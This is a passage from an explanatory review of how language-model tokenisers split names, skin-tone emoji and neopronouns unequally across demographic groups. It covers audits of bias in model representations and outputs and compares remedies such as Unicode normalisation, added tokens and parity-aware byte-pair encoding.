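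These counts use a loose test, in which a name qualifies if any of eight versions of it, varying in capitalisation and leading space, is a single token. *Mark* could therefore qualify just because *mark* is an ordinary word. In the middle of a sentence, a name usually has a capital letter and a space before it. Counting only that form reduces GPT-5's total from 13,575 to 6,769 and Aya's to 14,528. DeepSeek's total falls to zero, which is hard to believe and may result from how the test handled spaces.

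To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei kept 7,469 names. Each name had at least 100 recorded bearers, of whom at least 70% shared a race and at least 70% shared a gender. "Black" and "White" exclude Hispanic people here.

| Group associated with the name | Names | Single token in at least one tokeniser | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, female | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic, female | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
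| Black, male | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| White, female | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, female | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic, male | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, male | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| White, male | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |

White men's names were more than five times as likely as Black women's names to be a single token in at least one tokeniser. In every tokeniser tested, single-token names were more common among men's names than among women's, and among White names than among Black or Hispanic ones.

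Names that are single tokens in every model can still be represented differently from one model to another. Nayeem and Rafiei compared the embeddings of 7,460 names that are single tokens in all the openly available models they studied. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of similarities, models from the same family averaged 0.69 and models from different families averaged 0.54. Auditing the names in one model is therefore a poor substitute for auditing them in another.

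### What frequency and length explain

The percentages in the table don't account for how common or how long the names are. Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both with a logistic regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Among White names, 47.2% are a single token in at least one tokeniser, so the odds are 0.472/0.528, or 0.89. Among Black names, the share is 17.6% and the odds are 0.21. Dividing the odds for Black names by the odds for White names gives an odds ratio of 0.24. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

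The unadjusted ratios below are calculated from the percentages in the same way.

| Comparison | Unadjusted odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black names against White names | 0.24 | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.50) |
| Hispanic names against White names | 0.35 | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.55) |
| Asian or Pacific Islander names against White names | 0.97 | 1.55 (1.26 to 1.91) |
| Men's names against women's names | 2.9 | 3.36 (2.98 to 3.78) |

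A name's frequency and length also strongly affect whether it is a single token. Raising its log frequency by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 2.94, and raising its length by one standard deviation multiplies them by 0.51. Adjusting for frequency and length narrows the gap between Black and White names but leaves more than half of it. The adjustment does not narrow the gap between men's and women's names.

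The disparity for Black names and women's names probably arises because the regression adjusts for the wrong frequency. It uses the number of people with a name in public records, whereas BPE uses the number of times the string occurs in a body of text. Because BPE uses only counts, it can't treat two equally frequent strings of the same kind differently based on who has the name.

How often a name occurs in text can differ greatly from how many people have it. In the web, news and Wikipedia sample that Görge and colleagues examined, male terms outnumber female ones by about 2.5 to 1. If names follow the same pattern, a man's name will occur more often in text than an equally common woman's name. Many men's names, such as *Grant*, are also surnames or ordinary words. Short names such as *Min* match common abbreviations, which may be why Asian names do better after the adjustment. The study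 tested none of these explanations. If they are right, the remaining gaps come mostly from representation imbalance in the text, and partly from names that happen to be spelled like other words or abbreviations.

### Matched names inside the model

To find out whether splitting matters, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names, 25 for each of the eight groups in the table. One name in each pair is a single token in all three of their main models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. The other takes two or three tokens in each. They chose the pairs with the lowest mismatch score, which is

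|Δ log count| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ,

where Δ is the difference between the two names. Suppose one name has 400 bearers and five letters, and the other has 300 bearers and six letters. Of their bearers, 90% and 86% are Black, and 99% and 98% are women. If both names start with the same letter, the score is 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.015, or about 0.61.

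The model then received a short file on a person. Depending on the version, the person was applying for a research fellowship, an internship or a small-business loan, or was a patient awaiting assessment. The evidence in the file was strong, borderline or weak, and was the same for both names in a pair. The text ended with a request for one adjective to describe the person.

Nayeem and Rafiei calculated a score before the model gave its answer. They converted the model's internal state at an intermediate layer into probabilities for a short list of adjectives. Each adjective has a weight from −5 to 5, based on a dictionary of word sentiment, and the score is the sum of each adjective's probability times its weight. The following example uses real weights and invented probabilities.

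| Adjective (weight) | Single-token name | Split name |
|---|---|---|
| excellent (5.00) | 30% | 28% |
| promising (0.94) | 60% | 61% |
| lacking (−3.13) | 10% | 11% |
| Score | 1.75 | 1.63 |

The gap of 0.12 comes from shifts of one or two percentage points. For patients, the weights change sign, so *worried* counts as positive and *healthy* as negative, and a higher score means more concern.

They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and one layer per model, and the other half to measure the gaps. In the table, a positive number means the single-token name scored higher. The last column gives the average gap when they applied the same score to the model's final next-word prediction instead of the intermediate layer.

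| Scale | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Clinical (concern) | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending (trustworthiness) | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

All four averages are positive at the intermediate layer, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. But Qwen accounts for more than nine tenths of each average. In Llama the gaps are small, and in Ministral they are close to zero and one is negative. The averages are therefore weak evidence about models in general.

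The gaps are at least not caused by a few odd names, since an unrelated set of names showed nearly the same effect. Nayeem and Rafiei subtracted the average gap in the first half of the pairs from the gaps in the second half, and this removed 73% to 97% of the difference, depending on the scale.

The intermediate-layer gaps were positive in all eight groups when averaged over the models. For fellowships, the gap was 0.198 among women's names and 0.065 among men's. It was also larger among Black names (0.179) than among White ones (0.111), though each of these figures is based on 25 pairs and their intervals overlap. If splitting harms a name, Black women's names would be doubly disadvantaged, because tokenisers also split them most often.

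### The reversal at the output

The pattern is less clear in the last column of the table. By the time the models predicted the next word, the hiring gap had changed sign, so the split names had the more favourable adjectives. The clinical gap had also changed sign, the fellowship gap had become too small to distinguish from zero, and only the lending gap was still clearly positive.

Nayeem and Rafiei repeated the measurement on eight models, adding Aya, two Gemma 3 models, OLMo 3 and Phi-4. The next table shows the number of models in which the 95% interval lay entirely above or entirely below zero.

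| Scale | Intermediate layer: above / below / unclear | Output: above / below / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 7 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 6 / 1 |
| Hiring | 5 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 7 / 1 |
| Clinical | 5 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 5 / 2 |
| Lending | 3 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 2 / 4 |
| Total | 20 / 4 / 8 | 4 / 20 / 8 |

The totals are reversed between the intermediate layers and the outputs. The intermediate layers alone would suggest to an auditor that splitting makes a name look less competent, while the outputs alone would suggest the opposite. The outputs deserve more weight because they are closer to what a user sees, although a preference for one adjective over another is still quite different from a decision about a job.

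Part of the problem may be the intermediate measurement itself. The adjective probabilities that researchers extract from a middle layer, like a probe's outputs, may play no role in the model's own computation. The choice of layer also matters a lot. In the three-model comparison, at layer 18, Qwen's clinical gap was 0.170 and its lending gap was 0.154. In the eight-model comparison, at layer 30 and with a slightly different list of adjectives, its clinical gap was 0.984 and its lending gap was −0.070.

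Nayeem and Rafiei tried to show that the internal difference affects the model's choices. They pushed the internal representation of one name in a pair towards *competent* or *promising* and the other away from it, had the model choose between the two people, then repeated the test with the directions reversed. The probability of choosing a given person differed between the two edits by 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral, and it shifted in the expected direction for almost every pair.

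This is good evidence that the models can use such information, but weak evidence that the natural gap between single-token and split names affects their choices, because the researchers set the strength of the push. Llama responded as strongly as Qwen, even though its natural fellowship gap is only about a fourteenth the size of Qwen's.

### Why the matched pairs don't isolate the cause

Nayeem and Rafiei warn that their design doesn't isolate tokenisation as a cause, since they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. This problem is very hard to avoid with ordinary names. Suppose two names have equally many bearers in Florida, but three different tokenisers keep the first whole and split the second. The most likely reason is that the first occurs more often in writing, perhaps because a famous person or a town shares it. It will then also occur more often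 in the models' training text. Choosing pairs by token count therefore tends to reintroduce the frequency difference that matching names by number of bearers was meant to remove.

In *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), An and Rudinger tried to separate a name's length in tokens from its race and gender associations, using BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. A cleaner test would change how the tokeniser splits a name while keeping the text the same.

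Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model normally share a tokeniser, but their results can differ, which also suggests that the number of tokens doesn't determine the effect. In Llama, the gaps stayed small and positive after instruction tuning. In Qwen, however, the clinical gap went from 1.539 to −0.056, and in Gemma 3 the largest gap moved from fellowships to lending. If splitting a name has an effect, later training can evidently change its direction.

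The audit is useful even if splitting turns out to be harmless, because many tests of bias compare names. Suppose a researcher sends a model the same résumé under a White man's name and a Black woman's name. The White man's name is more likely to be a single token, so the comparison mixes the effect of the group with any effect of splitting. Nayeem and Rafiei advise researchers to check every name with the tokeniser of the model they are testing. Researchers can then choose names with equal token counts or report single-token and split names separately. They have to repeat the check for each model, since names that are balanced in one tokeniser may be unbalanced in another.

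### Skin-tone modifiers

Emoji are a simpler case than names because their skin-tone markers form a short, complete list. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025), the standard for these symbols, defines five skin-tone modifiers, from light to dark. Each is a separate character placed directly after the emoji it changes. Under the standard, a hand or face without a modifier should have an unrealistic colour, usually yellow. A dark-skinned thumbs-up is therefore the ordinary thumbs-up followed by the dark modifier, and an auditor can compare the tones by counting the tokens in each of the five modifiers.

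Li and colleagues counted the tokens for each emoji skin-tone modifier in four model families, using versions from 2024. Gemma 2 and Qwen2 use one token for each modifier, and Llama 3.2 uses three. Mistral 7B v0.3 uses two for each of the four lighter tones and five for the dark one.

Three of the four families therefore have token parity for skin tone, but they differ in how many tokens they use. Over 2,735 skin-toned emoji, the average length was 4.0 tokens in Gemma, 6.0 in Qwen, about 9.5 in Mistral and 10.1 in Llama. Emoji that show two people can need two modifiers and some invisible joining characters, and the longest in Mistral took 26 tokens. Li and colleagues point out that a dark-skinned emoji costs more to process in Mistral, since companies usually charge by the token. The three extra tokens add a trivial amount to the price of a single message, but only one group pays it.

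The way computers store text is a likely cause of Mistral's numbers, though Li and colleagues don't explain them. Most text is stored in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character and four for each skin-tone modifier. The table shows these bytes in hexadecimal, where each pair of symbols stands for one byte.

| Modifier | Bytes | Tokens in Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Light | F0 9F 8F BB | 2 |
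| Medium-light | F0 9F 8F BC | 2 |
| Medium | F0 9F 8F BD | 2 |
| Medium-dark | F0 9F 8F BE | 2 |
| Dark | F0 9F 8F BF | 5 |

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes Mistral 7B's tokeniser as BPE with byte fallback. The tokeniser can use a single token for a character in its vocabulary, and uses one token per byte for a character that isn't. It can therefore encode any character, but a missing four-byte character takes four tokens instead of one.

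That would give counts of 1 and 4, but the published counts are 2 and 5. The extra token is probably a space, because SentencePiece, the software library behind this tokeniser, normally adds a space at the start of a text, and the test presented each modifier by itself. Each lighter tone would then be a space and a whole character, and the dark tone would be a space and four bytes. In a real message, the modifier follows another emoji with no space between them, so the dark tone would take four tokens and each lighter tone would take one.

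This is an inference, though both numbers fit it exactly. Anyone with the tokeniser can check it by printing the tokens instead of counting them. Something similar may explain Llama's three tokens. A tokeniser that builds its vocabulary from bytes could have merged F0 and 9F, which begin nearly every emoji, and left the other two bytes separate. All five tones would then take three tokens each.

The dark modifier is probably missing from the vocabulary because it is rarely used. Mistral 7B v0.3 has a vocabulary of only 32,768 tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*, so rare characters have to be left out. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2018), in *Self-Representation on Twitter Using Emoji Skin Color Modifiers*, examined 595 million tweets from 2017. The two lightest tones made up 68% of all skin-toned emoji, and the darkest tone was the least common worldwide.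 *Skin Tone Emoji and Sentiment on Twitter* (2018) describes another collection of tweets, in which the light modifier alone accounted for 2.3% of all emoji. Mistral's tokeniser may not have been trained on tweets, but other web text may well have similar proportions.

Robertson and colleagues compared the emoji of 4,099 users with their profile photographs and found that people with darker skin were more likely to add a skin tone. More than 80% of those in the two darkest categories had done so at least once. The dark modifier is rare because dark-skinned people were a minority of the users, not because they avoid it. A vocabulary based on frequency therefore works worst for some of the people who use skin-tone modifiers most.

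The count of five tokens for the dark modifier also comes from an older model. According to Mistral AI's *Tokenizers*, the company has since moved from SentencePiece to tokenisers based on the tiktoken library. An auditor would have to count the tokens again for any current model.

### Equal tokens and unequal sentiment

If unequal token counts caused unequal treatment, Mistral should have the most uneven sentiment of the four. Li and colleagues measured sentiment on emoji of people in various roles, each in a plain version and five skin tones. They converted their classifier's estimates of negativity into shares that add up to 1. The imbalance score is

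Σ *pᵢ* log(6*pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of version *i*. With a perfectly even spread, each of the six versions would have a share of 16.7%. The table shows the average shares for three of the versions.

| Model | Tokens per modifier | Sentiment imbalance | Plain | Light | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1 | 0.006 | 16.3% | 16.4% | 17.5% |
| Mistral | 2, but 5 for dark | 0.031 | 12.7% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
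| Llama | 3 | 0.082 | 21.9% | 12.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen | 1 | 0.531 | 35.7% | 7.1% | 29.6% |

Token parity between skin-tone modifiers is not enough to make sentiment even. Gemma and Qwen both use one token for every modifier, but Gemma has the smallest sentiment imbalance and Qwen has the largest. Mistral, the only model without parity, has the second smallest. Mistral was also notably stable when Li and colleagues measured how far a change of tone moved the representation of a hand emoji.

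Four models are too few to establish much more than that. They differ in size, training text and nearly everything else, and Mistral might have been even more balanced if its dark modifier had been a single token. But in all four models, the dark tone has the largest share of negativity among the five skin tones. In three of them it has as many tokens as the others, so something other than token count must be responsible there. The most obvious candidates are the words around dark-toned emoji in the training text and the rarity of the emoji themselves.

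Qwen's sentiment is very uneven, but only part of that is a consistent tilt against one version. The published score of 0.531 is an average over many roles, and applying the formula to Qwen's average shares gives only about 0.23. More than half of the score therefore comes from roles that depart from the average pattern in different directions. Qwen's plain version, which has no modifier, also has an even larger share of the negativity than the dark one.

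### Which tone a model prefers

The direction of the bias is even less certain than its size. Li and colleagues ran two sets of WEAT-type association tests. The first compared the light and dark versions of 82 role emoji with a few "good" and "bad" emoji. The second compared all the skin-toned emoji with 15 pairs of word lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

In the first set, each side has only one emoji, so the standard deviation by which WEAT divides the gap is always half the size of the gap, and the result is +2 or −2 whatever that size. The average over the 82 roles therefore depends only on how many roles favoured each tone, and the published figures fit such counts exactly. Llama's average of 1.220, for example, corresponds to 66 roles in favour of the light version and 16 in favour of the dark one. The table converts the other averages in the same way.

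| Model | Roles in which the light version was closer to the good emoji | Average effect with the word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 75 of 82 | 0.243 |
| Gemma | 74 of 82 | −0.296 |
| Llama | 66 of 82 | −0.465 |
| Mistral | 11 of 82 | 0.203 |

A positive number in the last column means that the light tone was closer to the supposedly positive words. Llama's results favoured light skin in the first test and dark skin in the second. Gemma's also switched from light to dark, while Mistral's switched from dark to light. Only Qwen's results favoured the same tone in both tests.

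A negative average is hard to interpret as a preference for dark skin, partly because of the word lists. The average treats one side of every pair as more positive, which makes sense for pleasant and unpleasant words but not for all of the others. For example, it counts male terms as more positive than female ones, and words for mental illness, such as *hopeless*, as more positive than words for physical illness. In each of the four models, only two to five of the 15 tests comparing light and dark were statistically significant.

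All these tests also used emoji on their own, whereas people usually attach an emoji to a message. The model may represent a dark-skinned thumbs-up quite differently when it follows "great job" than when it appears alone. To find out whether the model treats the senders differently, researchers would have to give it the same message with each of the five modifiers and compare its replies.

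## Giving group markers equal tokens

At least four operations are called normalisation, and each could make comparable group markers enter a model in a more similar form. They differ in what they change and how much training they require.

| Operation | What changes | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting characters | The text, before the tokeniser cuts it | None |
| Adding whole tokens | A few entries in the vocabulary | Some further training, so that the model learns the new tokens |
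| Retraining the tokeniser | The whole vocabulary | Usually a new model |
| Reading bytes or characters | No learned vocabulary remains | Usually a new model |

Li and colleagues recommend "tokenizer normalization" for skin-toned emoji but don't specify which of these operations they mean. The choice matters because the easiest one either leaves skin tones unchanged or deletes them.

### Rewriting characters

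Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows some letters to be stored in two ways. The *ë* in *Zoë* can be a single character or a plain *e* followed by a separate character for the dots. The two versions look the same on a screen but consist of different bytes, so a tokeniser may cut them differently. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard ways to remove such differences:

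- NFC combines a letter and its mark into one character where it can.
- NFD separates them.
- NFKC and NFKD do the same, but also replace characters that differ mainly in appearance. For example, a raised 5 becomes an ordinary 5.

NFC is worth applying to a collection with many accented names, since otherwise the same name could have two token counts. It has no effect on most of the names in the previous section's audit, such as *Amara*, because all four forms leave unaccented English letters unchanged.

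The four forms also leave skin-tone modifiers unchanged. They can rewrite a character only if Unicode lists a decomposition for it, meaning a simpler character or sequence it stands for. The character record *U+1F3FB Emoji Modifier Fitzpatrick Type-1-2* lists none for the light modifier, and the dark modifier has none either. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the modifier in a dark-skinned thumbs-up therefore still takes more tokens than a lighter one after normalisation.

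Lower-casing, another common rewrite, gives *Mary* and *mary* the same tokens, but it also merges the name *Rose* with the flower and *Mark* with the verb. The tokeniser still splits a rare name such as *amara* into several tokens.

### Deleting the skin tone

A program can give every skin tone the same number of tokens by deleting the five modifiers, which turns every thumbs-up into the plain yellow one. In an emoji of two people, the program has to delete both modifiers, because the emoji standard advises against mixing people with and without a skin tone in one image.

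The objection to deleting skin tone modifiers is that it erases something the writer chose to say. Li and colleagues describe skin tones as a way for people to represent their own identity. In a 2026 draft of the emoji standard, the Unicode Consortium says it designed the modifiers to show the intended tone even on a device without the right picture, where a colour swatch appears after the emoji. Deletion also affects people with darker skin more, because they were more likely to use a modifier in the Twitter study by Robertson and colleagues. Not everyone accepts yellow as a neutral default, either. Li and colleagues cite research in which the default choice in technology often aligns with whiteness.

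Some programs, however, do not need the information that skin-tone modifiers carry. A system that sorts complaints about late parcels should give the same result whatever the skin tone of a thumbs-up emoji. It can delete the modifiers in a temporary copy, sort that copy, and keep the original message for the people who read and answer it. The Unicode Consortium takes a similar view of NFKC and NFKD. It warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", but compares them to lower-casing, which can help a program to identify the core meaning.

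The draft emoji standard also notes that gender is often unknown or irrelevant, as when someone asks whether there is a doctor on the plane. This is a weaker argument for deletion than it may seem, because the standard gives writers a neutral emoji if they don't want to specify a gender, whereas deletion removes a skin tone that the writer chose.

Deleting skin-tone modifiers works for narrow tasks like sorting parcels. It doesn't work for a chatbot, which may need the user's exact text, or for training text, since a model can't learn to use modifiers that have been removed. In Qwen2, plain role emoji had the most negative sentiment, so deleting the modifiers would treat all senders equally, but possibly less favourably than before.

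For Mistral 7B v0.3, a less destructive remedy would be to add the one skin-tone modifier that its vocabulary seems to lack. A similar approach has worked for languages. According to *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026), Churchill and Skiena added tokens for missing characters to Llama 3.2 1B, which improved the similarity of the model's internal representations for 12 low-resource languages. Nobody seems to have tried this with a skin-tone modifier.

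### Whole tokens for "xe"

The clearest test of added tokens concerns neopronouns, which some people use instead of *he*, *she* or *they*. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) studied *xe* in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's tokeniser keeps *xe* whole but splits its other forms.

| Form | *He* | *Xe*, original tokeniser | *Xe*, with added tokens |
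|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | xe | xe |
| Object | him | x + em | xem |
| Possessive before a noun | his | x + ir | xir |
| Possessive alone | his | x + irs | xirs |
| Reflexive | him + self | x + ir + self | xir + self |
| Fertility (tokens per word) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The last column follows from the list of tokens they added, which has no entry for *xirself*. That word should therefore end up in two pieces, just like *himself*. The procedure has four steps:

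1. List every form of the marker, with and without a capital letter. Each entry has to include the sign that this kind of tokeniser uses for a space before a word.
2. Add the entries to the vocabulary and check the result. If the tokeniser produces a separate space followed by *xe*, the model will learn to associate a bare space with the pronoun.
3. Enlarge the model's table of embeddings by one row for each new token, and fill the rows with starting values.
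4. Train the model on text that contains the marker.

For the last step, Ovalle and colleagues took 462,345 Wikipedia biographies that contain *he* or *she* and changed some of these pronouns to the matching form of *xe*. They swapped in one direction only and did not duplicate the text. Neopronouns made up 10% to 50% of the pronouns, depending on the version of the text.

The researchers then trained each model in four ways, using the original or the enlarged vocabulary and adjusting either all parameters or only the embeddings. The models with the original vocabulary are the control that most studies of names lack. They were trained on the same swapped biographies as the models with the enlarged vocabulary and differed from them only in how the tokeniser split the pronoun, so a difference in results can't come from how often *xe* occurred in the text.

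### What the test measured

Each test item introduces a person and their pronouns, then leaves a gap, as in "Upon recognizing Casey, the fan asked ___ for an autograph". The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to pronouns in the same grammatical form, such as *him*, *her* and *xem*, and take the most probable as its answer. If these three were the only options, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

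Two further measures test grammar. A case error occurs when the model prefers the wrong form of the right pronoun, such as *xir* where *xem* is correct. *Xe* has five forms, so random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. An insertion error occurs when the model prefers an ungrammatical version with an extra word, such as "asked the xem".

These are the results for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, when neopronouns made up 10% of the pronouns. The first three columns of figures show how often the model chose the right pronoun.

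| Training | "He" | "She" | "Xe" | Case errors, "xe" | Insertion errors, "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Original tokens, all parameters | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| New tokens, all parameters | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% | 56.9% | 27.0% |
| Original tokens, embeddings only | 86.5% | 72.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| New tokens, embeddings only | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 34.8% |

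Training on the swapped text alone raised correct use of *xe* from almost nothing to about 15%. Adding the new tokens more than doubled that figure when all the parameters were trained, and more than tripled it when only the embeddings were. Insertion errors barely changed with the original tokens and full training, but fell to 27% with the new tokens. The model apparently began to treat *xe* more like a pronoun and less like an unfamiliar noun.

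Even the best version still used the pronoun poorly. It chose another person's pronoun almost half the time, and its case error rate stayed near 60%, compared with 18% for *he* and 33% for *she*.

More text did not make up for the split tokens. The next table shows correct use of *xe* in the same model as the share of neopronouns in the text rises.

| Share of neopronouns | Original tokens, all parameters | New tokens, all parameters | Original tokens, embeddings only | New tokens, embeddings only |
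|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 36.0% | 18.1% | 48.0% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 58.4% |

With the original tokens, showing the model five times as many neopronouns made almost no difference. This is good evidence that splitting was part of the problem, not just the rarity of *xe*. In the second column, correct use fell as the model saw more examples, which is harder to explain. The published margins of about two points account only for the choice of test sentences, so some of these changes could be ordinary variation between training runs.

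Part of the advantage could also come from the scoring. The paper's formula compares the probabilities of single tokens, which works for *him* and for the new token *xem*, but it doesn't specify how to score *x* followed by *em*. A rule that scored only the first piece, for example, would treat split and whole pronouns differently even if the model had learned both equally well. The gap may be smaller in ordinary writing, judging by the paper's sample continuations. The 410-million-parameter model, trained with the original tokens, wrote "Xe's also a good friend of xir" about a person called Skyler. One sample is weak evidence, so a count of pronouns in freely written text would have been a useful check.

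The test is also limited to how well a model uses *xe*. Ovalle and colleagues did not examine which jobs, traits or feelings the models linked with the pronoun, and a model could use it perfectly while still associating it with negative words.

### Larger models and the cost to "he" and "she"

New tokens improved correct use of *xe* at every model size. These results are again for text with 10% neopronouns.

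| Model size | Untrained | Original tokens, all parameters | New tokens, all parameters | Original tokens, embeddings only | New tokens, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.7% | 14.5% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 53.6% |
| 160 million | 0.0% | 15.6% | 30.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| 410 million | 0.1% | 18.4% | 56.2% | 19.9% | 40.6% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% | 45.0% | 15.5% | 36.3% |

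Here "untrained" means without the extra training on biographies. Training only the embeddings worked better in the two smaller models, and training all the parameters worked better in the two larger ones. One possible reason is that embeddings make up much more of a small model, accounting for 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia and 15% in the largest. The researchers also used a learning rate ten times as high for embedding-only training, so the two methods differ in more than which parameters they change.

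Training only the embeddings cut computing time by 17% to 22%. Ovalle and colleagues reasoned that a model has already learned how English pronouns behave, so it should only need to learn where the new words fit.

The gain for *xe* sometimes came with a loss for other pronouns.

| Model size | "He": untrained | "He": new tokens, all | "He": new tokens, embeddings | "She": untrained | "She": new tokens, all | "She": new tokens, embeddings |
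|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 96.8% | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 83.5% | 72.2% |
| 160 million | 80.0% | 80.2% | 78.5% | 76.5% | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| 410 million | 72.8% | 63.6% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 78.5% | 84.7% | 76.8% | 66.6% | 56.5% | 44.6% |

In the smallest model, *he* lost almost 12 points after embedding-only training, while *she* lost none. In the three larger models, *she* lost more than *he* in five of the six comparisons, and up to 22 points in the largest model. Looking only at the smallest model would therefore mislead a developer about which pronoun usually loses more.

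The new tokens are not the main cause of these losses. In the smallest model, *he* fell to 86.5% with the original tokens and embedding-only training, nearly as far as with the new ones. Full training with the original tokens also lowered *she* by 8 to 15 points in all three larger models. But the new tokens can increase the losses. In the largest model with embedding-only training, *she* fell to 56.0% with the original tokens and 44.6% with the new ones. The highest score for *xe*, 58.4% in the smallest model, also came with the largest losses at that size, with *he* falling to 77.5% and *she* to 58.2%.

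The experiment has no control fine-tuning on unaltered biographies, so the losses could come from the swapped pronouns, which took some examples away from *he* and *she*, or from more training on a narrow kind of text. Ovalle and colleagues consider the trade acceptable because it helps the most disadvantaged group, and say that the right balance depends on the people affected. Their position is reasonable, but the trade isn't always necessary. Full training of the smallest model with new tokens raised *xe* by 37 points and *she* by 12, and lowered *he* by only 2.

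General ability mostly changed little, though the small models scored low to begin with. The exception was the largest model, whose accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 32.2% to 24.9% after full training with new tokens. It fell to 26.2% after full training with the original tokens, so most of the drop came from the training rather than the new tokens.

### Where a new embedding should start

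A new token has no history, so someone has to choose its first embedding. Ovalle and colleagues normally used small random numbers, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. They also tried to give the model a head start by using the embeddings of the matching forms of *he* and *she*. The idea is that *xem* should begin near the average of *him* and *her*:

*e*(xem) = ½[*e*(him) + *e*(her)].

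In the smallest model with 10% neopronouns, *xe* was used correctly less often with averaged starting values than with random ones, although averaging seems sensible because the three words have the same grammatical role. Correct use was 24.4% with averaged values and 37.8% with random ones when all parameters were trained, and 43.0% and 53.6% when only the embeddings were trained.

With full training, the disadvantage of averaging held at every model size and share of neopronouns tested. With embedding-only training, averaging did better in three of eight comparisons. Averaging likely tends to do worse because the test requires the model to distinguish *xem* from *him* and *her*, and a token that starts halfway between *him* and *her* must first move away from both. Averaging might do better on a test of grammar alone, but it did not consistently reduce case errors.

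Names would pose a harder problem than pronouns. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) warns about undertrained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but have seldom appeared in training. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", made GPT models behave erratically. A name that gets its own token but occurs only a few times could have the same problem, because its embedding would stay close to its random starting values. If the name were split into familiar pieces, those pieces would at least have trained embeddings. Ovalle and colleagues avoided undertraining *xe* by writing it into many biographies. Tokens added for rare names probably need counterfactual text as well.

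### Retraining the tokeniser for parity

Adding tokens one by one is practical for a handful of pronouns, but not for half a million names. The alternative is to change the rule for building the tokeniser's vocabulary. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) did this for languages in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*.

Ordinary BPE gives most of the vocabulary to the languages with the most text. The parity-aware version first finds the language that is currently worst off. It measures this by the compression rate,

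CR(*ℓ*) = amount of text in language *ℓ* / number of tokens it takes.

To make the amounts comparable, the researchers use the same sentences translated into every language. At each step, the program selects

*ℓ** = the language with the lowest CR(*ℓ*),

counts pairs only in the training text of that language, merges the most frequent one, and applies the merge to all the languages. Then it measures again. If 1,000 sentences take 30,000 tokens in English and 90,000 in Tamil, the next merge comes from the Tamil text.

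Foroutan and colleagues also describe three variants for less ideal conditions. The first is a hybrid that makes the first half of the merges in the ordinary way and the second half by the parity rule. The second limits how often the program can pick the same language, so that it doesn't get stuck on one it can't compress any further. The third uses a target rate for each language instead of translations.

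They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content and approaches 1 as the counts become more unequal. With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the coefficient fell by 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007, while overall compression was essentially unchanged. The version based on target rates lowered it only to 0.040.

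To see whether more equal tokenisation harmed the models, the researchers trained language models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. Compared with ordinary BPE, average accuracy with the hybrid rose in 14 languages and fell in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. More equal tokenisation therefore did little harm but brought no clear gain in accuracy. The tested models used only hybrid versions, which are slightly less equal than the version with the lowest Gini score.

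In a later comparison, *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including English and Chinese. At a vocabulary of 90,000, parity-aware BPE reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.220 to 0.028, but ordinary BPE scored slightly higher on all six multiple-choice benchmarks and in both directions of translation. For example, ordinary BPE scored 40.6% against 40.4% on a test of logical inference, and 61.0% against 58.7% on a test of cause and effect. The parity-aware tokeniser also produced 14% more tokens from the same training text, which made training slower.

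### Reading bytes

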